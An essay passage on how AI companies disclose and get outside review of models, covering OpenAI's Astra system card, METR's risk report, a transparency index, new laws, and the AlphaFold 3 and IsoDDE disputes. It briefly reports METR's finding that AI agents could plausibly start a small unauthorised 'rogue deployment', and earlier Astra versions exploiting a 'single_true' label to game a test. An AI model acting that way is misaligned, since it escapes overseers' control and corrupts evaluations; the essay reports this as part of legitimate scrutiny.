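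OpenAI ran HealthBench itself, and on 22 September, 19 days after publication, it replaced Astra's scores because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. OpenAI didn't say in its note who found the mistake or how large it was. Outsiders can catch such a mistake much more easily when the test is public, and they would have had no way to find one in the Codex test.

### Company testing compared with peer review

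OpenAI decided which tests to run on Astra, which outside groups to invite and when to release the model. In peer review, the journal's editor chooses the referees and waits for their reports before deciding whether to publish. A company can also choose which results to advertise, as the earlier count of benchmarks in launch announcements showed, although a system card usually has many more results than the announcement. When Astra came out, OpenAI also published the card's safety overview as a separate post, and many people presumably read only that.

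The company also sets the thresholds for its own tests. OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether Astra could help experts design dangerous biological agents, and set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the thresholds on all three. The new tests may well be better than the old ones, which had faults. In one retired test, some earlier versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers there were from a label containing "single_true". But in a journal, someone other than the author would have had to agree that the new thresholds made sense.

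The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a sharper version of this complaint about Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He objects to a change in the company's threshold for dangerous biological capability. A model used to cross it by significantly helping people who wanted to cause harm, but now it has to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which he points out is harder. He also notes that in its safety policy Anthropic called the change a revision, while in the system card it called it a "clarification". His criticism seems fair, because someone who read only the card could easily miss that the company had raised the threshold.

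The company also makes the decision that a journal editor would make. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, after a recommendation from an internal safety group that had seen a longer, unpublished report. At Anthropic, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team tests for dangerous capabilities, a second team criticises its work, the result goes to the officer responsible for the safety policy, and then the chief executive decides. These people can delay a launch, which no journal can do, but they all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

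The outside testers get much more access than referees do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra that OpenAI had adjusted not to refuse dangerous questions. Apollo could read the model's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. A referee normally gets a manuscript and perhaps some code, and could never find out from these how often a model falsifies data. Having both would be useful, because a good referee might notice a flaw in the argument that three days of testing would miss.

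OpenAI also published unflattering findings, including UK AISI's results on Astra's attacks in simulation. Publishing them counts in the company's favour but doesn't show whether it left anything out.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to get more independence from the companies it examines. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, and to the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

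METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits after hearing their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could have left the project without the public knowing, up until it approved the use of its information. They could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers about this only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.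 It says its need for good relations with them affected these choices.

According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. The main pressure on METR is that a company that dislikes a report can refuse to take part in the next one, which would leave METR with very little to study. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A journal is in a stronger position because it has plenty of other papers to publish.

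METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the group's study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far. METR is an interested party, but probably few outsiders have seen as much of four competing companies at once. Companies could leave the study quietly, which is a real weakness, though authors can withdraw a paper from a journal just as quietly.

METR has also produced something very close to a referee report. In May 2026 it published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued in that section that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It gave METR additional unpublished material for the review. METR published both its assessment of the original text and an updated assessment that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers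 can compare the two, which most journals don't allow.

But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the review came too late to affect the release. It could still improve the company's argument about the model, and perhaps affect how the company handled later ones.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models and their practices. It covers 15 areas, including where the training data came from, how the company deals with risks and how people use the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the 13 companies scored in the third edition averaged 40 points.

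IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and it lets auditors and other outside groups see the data. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about their data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall since then probably overstates the change, because the researchers revised their criteria for 2025 and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that all finished in the bottom half. Individual companies' scores are better evidence, though the new criteria affect them too. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

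OpenAI ranks low despite publishing very long system cards, probably because the cards are mostly about safety tests. The index also gives points for information on training data, computing power, use and effects on society, and the researchers found the whole industry opaque on these four subjects. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released open models, but Stanford HAI describes the companies as quite opaque.

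Sometimes the document is late or never appears. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025. Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments to release them. A company can launch a model before writing its card, so early customers have to decide whether to use the model without that information.

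### What the law requires

Governments have started to make some of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. The law doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, so a company could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

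The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, which is more than OpenAI offered for GPT-4, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Much of the most detailed information goes to officials and may never become public.

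New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours.

None of these laws requires journal review. A company can meet its duty to publish with a document much like the system card it already writes, so the laws give it no new reason to submit a paper. Unlike journal editors, state and EU officials can fine a company that doesn't produce the required document. Whether they will also ask what a referee would, such as how much of the fall in Astra's flags came from less revealing reasoning, will depend on how many technical experts they employ.

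## AlphaFold 3: a Nature paper published without its code

Google DeepMind submitted a paper on AlphaFold 3 to *Nature* rather than describing the model only in its own report, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code, although one of the referees had repeatedly asked for it. DeepMind released the code six months later, after more than 1,000 scientists had signed a protest.

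Nature's editors had leverage during the review because DeepMind had previewed its results on its website but did not open the model to the public until the paper came out. The editors could have required DeepMind to release the code as a condition of publication, but they chose not to.

### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Other researchers soon found that it could also predict how proteins fit together, and DeepMind trained a version specifically to do this. But AlphaFold 2 works only on proteins, so it can't predict where a drug attaches to a protein or how a protein binds to DNA.

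AlphaFold 3 can predict both, as well as structures that contain RNA, ions or chemically modified proteins. Abramson, Adler and colleagues explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) that the older model built its structures from parts specific to amino acids, which made other chemicals awkward to handle. The new one predicts the position of each atom directly. During training, the team added random noise to the positions of atoms in known structures, and the model learned to recover the true positions. To make a new prediction, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, using the same procedure for drug molecules and proteins.

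The most important result for drug discovery came from PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures in which a small molecule is attached to a protein. Abramson and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms were typically less than 0.2 nanometres out of place. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, an established program for this task, even though Vina used information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. The team trained a separate version of the model for the test, using only structures released by September 2019, so that its training data couldn't include the answers.

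The paper also reports failures. In 4.4% of cases in this test, the model got the handedness of a molecule wrong, like predicting a left glove instead of a right one. It sometimes predicts an orderly structure for a part of a protein that has none. It also predicts still images of molecules that move. One protein in the paper closes only when a drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 shows it closed with or without the drug.

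### From the paper to the code

Instead of code, DeepMind supplied pseudocode, a readable description of an algorithm's steps that computers can't run. It also opened AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use, with a limit of ten predictions a day. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

A higher limit didn't help anyone who wanted to test the model on new drugs, because the website accepted only a short list of small molecules. In *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals* (2024), James Fraser, who studies protein structure at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), counted 20 natural metabolites and ions on the list. He complained that scientists couldn't even reproduce the figures in the AlphaFold 3 paper. DeepMind had published its PoseBusters predictions with the paper, so readers could compare those with the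 known structures, but they couldn't test whether the model did as well on a new drug molecule.

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the paper's referees, told the editors that "publishing the paper without code would be a mistake", GEN reports. In his review he described uses that other researchers had made of AlphaFold 2's open code and that DeepMind had not offered itself, such as running very large numbers of predictions and adapting the method to particular types of protein. Dunbrack never got the code, and *Nature* published the revised paper without showing it to him, although he contacted the journal several times. The public knows about this because Dunbrack spoke about it, whereas *Nature* later published the referees' reports for the language model DeepSeek-R1.

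Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Fraser, then wrote an open letter to *Nature*. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that the referees did not have the code, that the website was too limited to check the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They submitted the letter on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein folding paper*.

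DeepMind gave way quickly. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, said they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. *Nature* welcomed the promise in an unsigned editorial on 22 May, so DeepMind must have made it within two weeks of publication. The letter passed 1,000 signatures by 28 May and ended with over 1,050.

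DeepMind posted the code on 11 November, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a message sent to a UCSF mailing list that day. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but to get the weights, scientists had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only those with an academic affiliation could apply, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* adds that DeepMind decides whether to grant each request.

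*Nature* attached an *Addendum* (2024) to the paper on 27 November. In it, Abramson and colleagues link to the "inference code", which runs a trained model but doesn't train a new one.

### Nature's code policy

*Nature*'s rules on code were stricter than its publisher's general policy. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting standards and availability of data, materials, code and protocols*, as it stood in October 2023, required authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications" as a condition of publication. It also required them to give editors and referees, on request, any new code central to the paper's main claims. *Nature* was one of 20 journals whose referees checked such code, and for these checks the policy required authors to release the code during review and again at publication.

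Other parts of the policy are looser. In one passage, releasing code at publication is only "best practice". In another, the editors can consider any reason an author gives for not sharing code, and they "reserve the right to decline the paper if important code is unavailable".

*Nature* relied on this last passage in its editorial, according to a footnote that Wankowicz and colleagues added to their letter. The passage reads like a warning to authors, but it implies that editors may accept a reason and publish anyway. It doesn't list acceptable reasons, and editors don't have to tell readers which one they accepted. *Nature* therefore probably stayed within its rules when it published the paper. Its treatment of Dunbrack is harder to defend, since referees are supposed to check the code themselves under the policy.

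Authors also have to tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit a paper. If DeepMind did so, the editors knew before they chose referees that the code might not be available, and they could have settled the question then. The policy gives them much less power after publication. A reader who can't get the code may complain to the chief editor, who can attach a public statement to the paper or refer the matter to the authors' funding institution, which in this case was presumably Google.

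Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, described the policy more mildly. She told Retraction Watch that it was designed to make code available "upon reasonable request". A request from one of the paper's own referees would seem to qualify. She also said that *Nature* accepts that authors sometimes can't share code openly. In such cases the editors work with them on alternatives, such as pseudocode for the referees.

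### The editors' defence and the critics' reply

Most of the world's research is now privately funded and doesn't appear in peer-reviewed journals, according to GEN's summary of *Nature*'s editorial. The editors' main argument was that journals should therefore work with company scientists so that more of them submit their research for review. They thought a reviewed paper spreads knowledge and helps others verify and reproduce the work, even if some of the code is missing. They called their decision on AlphaFold 3 an "opportunity for conversation".

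This argument has some merit. Ioannidis and his colleagues found that many AI start-ups have never led a paper, so a journal that refuses every company with a secret will publish little of their work. The AlphaFold 3 paper also contains much more than OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Abramson and colleagues describe the model's design, name the public databases they trained it on, give the cut-off dates and show examples of its mistakes. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, thought the pseudocode was good enough to start rebuilding the model from it.

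The editors may also have been right to worry about losing such papers. Isomorphic later described IsoDDE, a drug-design model, only in a company report. But the editors probably overestimated the risk if they feared that DeepMind would withdraw AlphaFold 3 rather than share the code. Within two weeks of publication, the company promised to release the code, so it can't have ruled out sharing it.

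Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions, but object to a company gaining the prestige of a journal article without letting other scientists reproduce the work. They write that the paper discloses only as much as would suit "an announcement on a company website". Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, told *Nature* that the journal had published an advertisement, or "at best a white paper". Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, suggests that DeepMind should have stuck to a preprint until it was ready to share everything. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, thought even a blog post would have been enough.

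The critics think a *Nature* article should mean that somebody outside the company has been able to test the main claims. Many referees never run the code even when they have it, but Dunbrack, who refereed this paper, wanted to run the model and couldn't. He could assess only the method and the reported results.

The letter's other charge is that *Nature* applied its policy unequally. AlQuraishi called it a "seemingly double standard", in which academics must provide their code and an industrial laboratory doesn't have to, and worried that it would lower standards across the field. Wankowicz and colleagues don't name a university team that *Nature* turned down for withholding its code, so they haven't shown that the editors would have treated academics differently. But the editorial makes their charge more plausible. *Nature* argued that journals need to attract research from companies, and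 a university group that wanted to keep its code private couldn't have used that argument.

Without the code, readers couldn't check the paper or study what the model had learned. In May 2024, a few days after AlphaFold 3 came out, AlQuraishi and Nazim Bouatta of Harvard published OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers can train themselves. This let them test what AlphaFold 2 had learned. They found that a version trained only on proteins with one common structural pattern, the alpha helix, could still roughly predict another, the beta sheet. Nobody outside DeepMind could run that kind of experiment on AlphaFold 3, even after the inference code came out in November.

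### Biosecurity and Isomorphic's business

Skipper also said that biosecurity, meaning the risk that someone could use the work to cause biological harm, is one of many factors the editors consider in decisions about code. She didn't say how much it had counted in the decision on AlphaFold 3. In principle, it is a good reason to keep a model private.

DeepMind's own assessment makes it hard to accept biosecurity as the reason for withholding the code. On the day the paper came out, Griffin, Howard and colleagues concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind could safely release the model. They found no "material uplift" in risk compared with other good structure prediction tools already available. The company had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security, and an internal safety council had reviewed the assessment. Griffin and colleagues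 pointed out that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and can't design new molecules. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, already contains structures from viruses and other pathogens.

Their conclusion applied only to a launch on DeepMind's own website, and they listed Google's secure storage of the model among their precautions. Griffin and colleagues don't argue that the website was safe but downloadable weights were not, although that would be consistent with the conclusion. They also don't give biosecurity as a reason for withholding the code.

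They did announce one restriction, blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the website. They presented this mainly as an experiment to learn how DeepMind might screen requests to more powerful models in future.

Johnson makes a good comparison with AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model for studying rare genetic diseases that *Science* published in 2023. DeepMind released that model's code but held back other parts to prevent unsafe uses, and said so in the paper. Other scientists could therefore rebuild the model with a lot of work, but someone with bad intentions couldn't simply download it. DeepMind could have done the same with AlphaFold 3 if it had been worried about misuse.

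DeepMind gave a commercial reason instead. On launch day Kohli told *Nature*'s news reporters that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", a remark quoted by both Fraser and Johnson. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 in its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners, and competitors with the full model could have done the same. The value of that advantage is uncertain. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe warned that a better structure doesn't show which target to aim at or whether a drug will be toxic.

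The terms of the November release fit this reason much better than the biosecurity one. They bar drug companies from using the code or weights commercially, although these companies seem an unlikely source of biological attacks. People at Moderna, Genentech and Sanofi had signed the open letter, and they gained much less from the release than academics did. Academics can get the weights within days and run them on a university computer, where the website's block on viral sequences presumably has no effect. DeepMind can refuse suspicious requests, which gives some protection, but it made its promise within two weeks of publication, when nothing about the risk had obviously changed.

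The commercial reason doesn't explain everything either. If a non-commercial licence was enough to protect Isomorphic in November, it could probably have done so in May. Perhaps DeepMind wanted a six-month lead, or hadn't yet worked out the terms. It is also unclear why Dunbrack couldn't see the code in confidence, unless DeepMind was worried that a referee might pass it on or learn too much from it.

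### Why DeepMind released the code

There is little evidence that *Nature* brought about the code's release. The journal had the most influence before 8 May, when it could still refuse the paper, but it published the paper without the code. In an editorial two weeks later, it called DeepMind's promise "an important step" and said it would update the paper once the code was out. Fraser credits the letter and the wider outcry, and specifically not *Nature*. Johnson pointed out in July that a post on X was not a binding agreement between DeepMind and the journal. The editors may have pressed the company in private, but they could presumably have done that just as well before publication.

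The timing points much more strongly to the protest as the reason for DeepMind's promise. On 8 May Kohli defended restricted access as the right balance. The letter then went online, and DeepMind made its promise after more than 500 scientists had signed. The *Nature* news story about the November release also describes the company as having "swiftly reversed course" after criticism from scientists.

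The protest more likely changed DeepMind's mind, or made it commit to a release it had only been considering, than had no effect on a plan to release the code all along. Kohli didn't mention a release on launch day, when a promise would have had little downside for the company and spared it a good deal of anger. Still, Kohli and Jaderberg said their team was "working on" a release, which could mean that the work had started before anyone complained. An outsider can't tell from the dates whether the protest changed DeepMind's mind or turned a possible release into a commitment, and would need to see what DeepMind's managers were planning in April.

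Competition from other versions of the model can't explain the promise in May, because DeepMind's pseudocode was at most two weeks old and nobody could have built a comparable model from it in that time. AlQuraishi's group had only just started. On 6 June, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024) still described researchers who aimed to build fully accessible versions. DeepMind may have expected them to succeed eventually, as they had with AlphaFold 2, and preferred that scientists use its own model. No public evidence shows whether its managers thought this way.

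By November, AlphaFold 3 had competitors. In its account of the code release, the bioinformatics website CBIRT listed several alternatives, including versions from the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance (ByteDance's is called Protenix) and Chai-1, which the start-up Chai Discovery had released in September. Boltz-1, an open model from MIT researchers that companies can also use, came out about a week after DeepMind released its code, so its appearance can't have caused DeepMind's release, though DeepMind might have heard that it was coming.

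These models could have made it easier for DeepMind to keep its promise, since withholding the code protected less and less. But DeepMind released the code almost exactly six months after the paper, so it seems more likely that it was meeting its own deadline than reacting to a competitor. A release in September, just after Chai-1, would have been stronger evidence that competition influenced the decision.

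The alternatives also hadn't fully caught up. Other teams have "gotten close, but not super precise", Wankowicz said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. OpenFold3 grew out of work like AlQuraishi's, and its developers blame the gap on small technical settings that appear in neither DeepMind's code nor the paper's supplement. So DeepMind still had something to protect in November, and it kept doing so through the licence. The difficulty also supports the letter's warning that pseudocode was a poor substitute for the actual code.

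*Nature* may still have helped indirectly. The signatories could quote a written policy and ask why the editors hadn't followed it, which made their complaint much harder to dismiss. OpenAI had withheld far more about GPT-4 a year earlier, but it hadn't submitted the work to a journal, so no journal policy applied. If DeepMind had announced AlphaFold 3 in a blog post, scientists would probably have complained about the missing code, but it is doubtful that 1,000 of them would have signed a letter about it.

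## IsoDDE: a drug-design model described only in a company report

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a model that the company says predicts how drugs bind to proteins far better than AlphaFold 3. It published a blog post and a 27-page technical report on the model. It didn't release code or weights, or open a website where other scientists could try the model, like the one DeepMind had opened for AlphaFold 3.

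Isomorphic Labs posted its report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), on Zenodo, a public repository that stores research files without refereeing them. The deposit page names only the "Isomorphic Labs Team" as author, and the licence lets anyone copy and reuse the text. The report is therefore more open than many journal articles, although the model is completely closed.

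### What Isomorphic claims

IsoDDE predicts the structure of a protein together with whatever is attached to it, such as a drug molecule or an antibody. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to its target, and it finds pockets on a protein where a drug might attach, using only the protein's amino acid sequence.

The table shows Isomorphic's main results, taken from the trade-press article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Isomorphic measured all the IsoDDE scores itself.

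| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | Correct structures of proteins with small molecules | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, small molecules | Correct structures | 75.99% | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| FoldBench, antibodies | Correct structures | 75.58% | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| 334 new antibody complexes | Highly accurate structures | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
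| FEP+ 4 | Correlation with measured binding strength | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| OpenFE | Correlation with measured binding strength | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| CASP16 | Correlation with measured binding strength | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Binding pockets | Precision and recall combined (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Hidden binding pockets | Precision and recall combined (1 is perfect) | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

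Boltz-2 is an open model that researchers at MIT released in 2025, and P2Rank is a widely used open program for finding pockets.

The antibody results are the most impressive, though IsoDDE still missed the high standard in most of the 334 cases. Its success rate rose to 59% when Isomorphic ran it from 1,000 random starting points per case. Drug companies care about this task because many of their best-selling medicines are based on antibodies.

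The binding-strength results are more mixed. Chemists get their best estimates from physics simulations, which can take many hours of computing per molecule and need a good structure of the protein to start from. IsoDDE did little more than match the simulations on OpenFE, but even matching them would be very useful because IsoDDE needs no experimental structure. In CASP16, a 2024 contest, entrants made predictions before they could see the measurements. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE long afterwards, so its CASP16 predictions presumably weren't blind.

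Isomorphic Labs (2026) illustrates the search for pockets with cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for disposal. For 15 years researchers believed it had one main pocket where a drug could bind. Then a 2026 study found a second, which is hidden until a molecule binds there, and Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE located both from the sequence alone. But Isomorphic chose this example after the study had published the second pocket's location. The score of 0.17 for hidden pockets in general suggests the model would often do much worse.

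### What outsiders can check

Most of these tests are public, so other scientists can at least check Isomorphic's scores for competing models. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench for *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*. It got 61.2% of the small-molecule cases and 52.4% of the antibody cases right, compared with 64.9% and 47.9% in Isomorphic's report. The differences go in both directions and probably come from the settings, so there is no sign that Isomorphic understated AlphaFold 3's performance.

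Nobody outside the company can do the same for IsoDDE. The blogger amorehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that third parties can't verify the claims without a way to submit their own molecules to the model.

Isomorphic also disclosed very little about how the model works. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, told Endpoints News that the gains came from a "combination of everything", including "some real big changes" to the architecture, but he didn't say what those changes were. According to the article, which Patsnap Synapse reposted, it isn't clear which models make up the engine.

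Isomorphic's partners may be able to test some version of IsoDDE, but perhaps not the one in the report. In a *Nature* story that also appeared in Scientific American as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had developed other versions that use different data, including some for work with partners. Good results with a partner's version therefore wouldn't confirm the published scores.

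### Why the training data matters

The comparison with AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses depends on what counts as a new molecule. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes the benchmark as 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all from the public Protein Data Bank. The benchmark's designers grouped the cases by how closely they resemble structures in the training data. In the hardest group, the similarity is at most 20 out of 100, so a model can't do well just by reproducing a near-identical training case.

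This works if the testers know what the model was trained on. AlphaFold 3 and most of its open successors were trained on public structures released by September 2021, so anyone can work out which later structures are new to them. But a drug company might have determined in 2019 how one of its compounds attaches to a protein and kept the structure private. If a university group then published a very similar structure in 2023, it would be new by the public record, but a model trained on the company's files would already have had nearly the same structure in its training data.

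A cut-off date doesn't solve this problem, because the private structure is older than the cut-off. Isomorphic gives a date but doesn't disclose what its training data contained. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) therefore left IsoDDE out of their comparison of methods for predicting binding strength, concluding that IsoDDE's better scores might simply reflect different training data.

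Leaked answers would have to be very common to explain the whole gain on Runs N' Poses. If IsoDDE solved 90% of the cases whose answers had effectively leaked and 23.3% of the others, the same rate as AlphaFold 3, then about 40% of the hardest cases would have to be leaked for it to reach 50%. That seems unlikely, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, though a smaller amount of leakage could have exaggerated it.

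Private data could also have helped legitimately, because a model that has seen more kinds of pocket should do better on pockets that really are new. The source of the improvement wouldn't matter to Isomorphic's partners, but it would matter to other scientists, who can copy a better algorithm but not a private collection of structures.

The missing information is probably more serious for binding strength. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that leakage between training and test data happens very easily in this kind of work, and that Isomorphic didn't describe how it had separated the two. Pandit and colleagues' own model uses no three-dimensional structure. It learns from 1.7 million published measurements, relying mostly on the tendency of similar molecules to bind similarly, yet it matched or beat Boltz-2 on four tests, including the three in Isomorphic's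 report. A company with a large private store of measurements could therefore get very good scores without a better method.

### Praise, doubts and the "secret sauce"

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had called *Nature*'s treatment of AlphaFold 3 a double standard, said IsoDDE was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". The results on unfamiliar molecules impressed him most, and he thought Isomorphic must have done something new to get them. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he added. James Fraser, another critic of the AlphaFold 3 paper, also praised the results and expected other groups to need time, and probably hints about the method, to catch up.

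Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, was less sure that Isomorphic had found a new method. He noted on X that the company had tried extensively to work with drug companies and possibly get access to their private structures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much any extra data had helped. Schaarschmidt later said Isomorphic uses public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. This supports del Alamo's doubt but doesn't resolve it, because Schaarschmidt was describing a general strategy, not the data that went into the tested version.

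Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now runs a company built around it, doesn't think private data was essential. His own team was making gains with public data, and he called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". Corso knows the problem as well as almost anyone, but his company's open models depend on his being right. Ramy Farid is the chief executive of Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software that Isomorphic claims to beat. He complained that the report had too little detail on that comparison and could easily mislead readers. His complaint seems fair despite his commercial interest.

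Jaderberg said Isomorphic had no plans to reveal its "secret sauce", and said only that the model's success came from a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. He hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. It might do so by showing them what is possible, but it gives them little help in achieving it. In the published interviews, he doesn't cite safety or the risk of misuse as a reason for withholding the details.

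The more likely reason is commercial, as it was with AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic has deals with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions, and it raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026. In its press release about the funding, the company described its approach as having "proprietary AI and data at the core" and cited the IsoDDE results as evidence of the model's accuracy (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

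There is no public sign that Isomorphic has submitted the work to a journal. A journal would have had a lot to negotiate with the company, which hadn't released any part of the model. Isomorphic asks scientists to cite the Zenodo report, and *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper from November, still cites it as a technical report, now in a second version. *Nature*'s editors had defended publishing AlphaFold 3 without its code partly because they wanted companies to keep publishing research in journals. That flexibility didn't lead Isomorphic to publish this work in *Nature*, though a stricter policy probably wouldn't have either.

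Other scientists already repeat some of the company's claims as established results. *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*, a review of AlphaFold's uses in natural-product research, states that IsoDDE "achieved substantially higher success rates" than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. A reader of that passage could easily miss that only Isomorphic had measured these rates.

### Open models since February

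In July 2026 the OpenDDE project at Aureka AI Research released an open model that it says reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) discloses the information Isomorphic withheld, including each dataset's share at every stage of training and the September 2021 cut-off. Anyone can download the weights and training code, but training the model took about 414,000 hours of processor time on AI chips, which few university groups could afford.

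The claim to have matched IsoDDE is weaker than it sounds. Aureka's team reports 70.0% on the FoldBench antibody test, below Isomorphic's 75.58%, and writes that a gap remains. The team also says it focused on proteins and antibodies and doesn't claim that the model is optimised for docking small molecules or ranking them by binding strength, two of the main things Isomorphic says its model does well.

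Jang and colleagues then tested OpenDDE independently. It scored 59.4% on the FoldBench antibody cases, more than ten points below its developers' figure, and 55.3% on small molecules, worse than AlphaFold 3. The developers may have used more attempts per case or a slightly different set of cases, but the result still shows how much a score can change when someone else runs the test. If IsoDDE's antibody score fell by as much, it would be about 65%, still well ahead of AlphaFold 3 but no longer clearly ahead of the best open methods. Jang and colleagues reached 68.2% by combining information from several models.

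On unfamiliar small molecules, the open models are much further behind. In Jang and colleagues' tests on a low-similarity subset of Runs N' Poses, AlphaFold 3 solved 28.9% of cases, ESMFold2 27.8% and Protenix 21.1%. The subset may differ from Isomorphic's, but none of these models came close to 50%. If Isomorphic's figure is right, Corso's new baseline was still unmatched on this test in September 2026.

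### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* says that most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company. Some now work on Google's Gemini models, enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others went to Isomorphic. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who co-authored the AlphaFold 3 paper, were to join him there.

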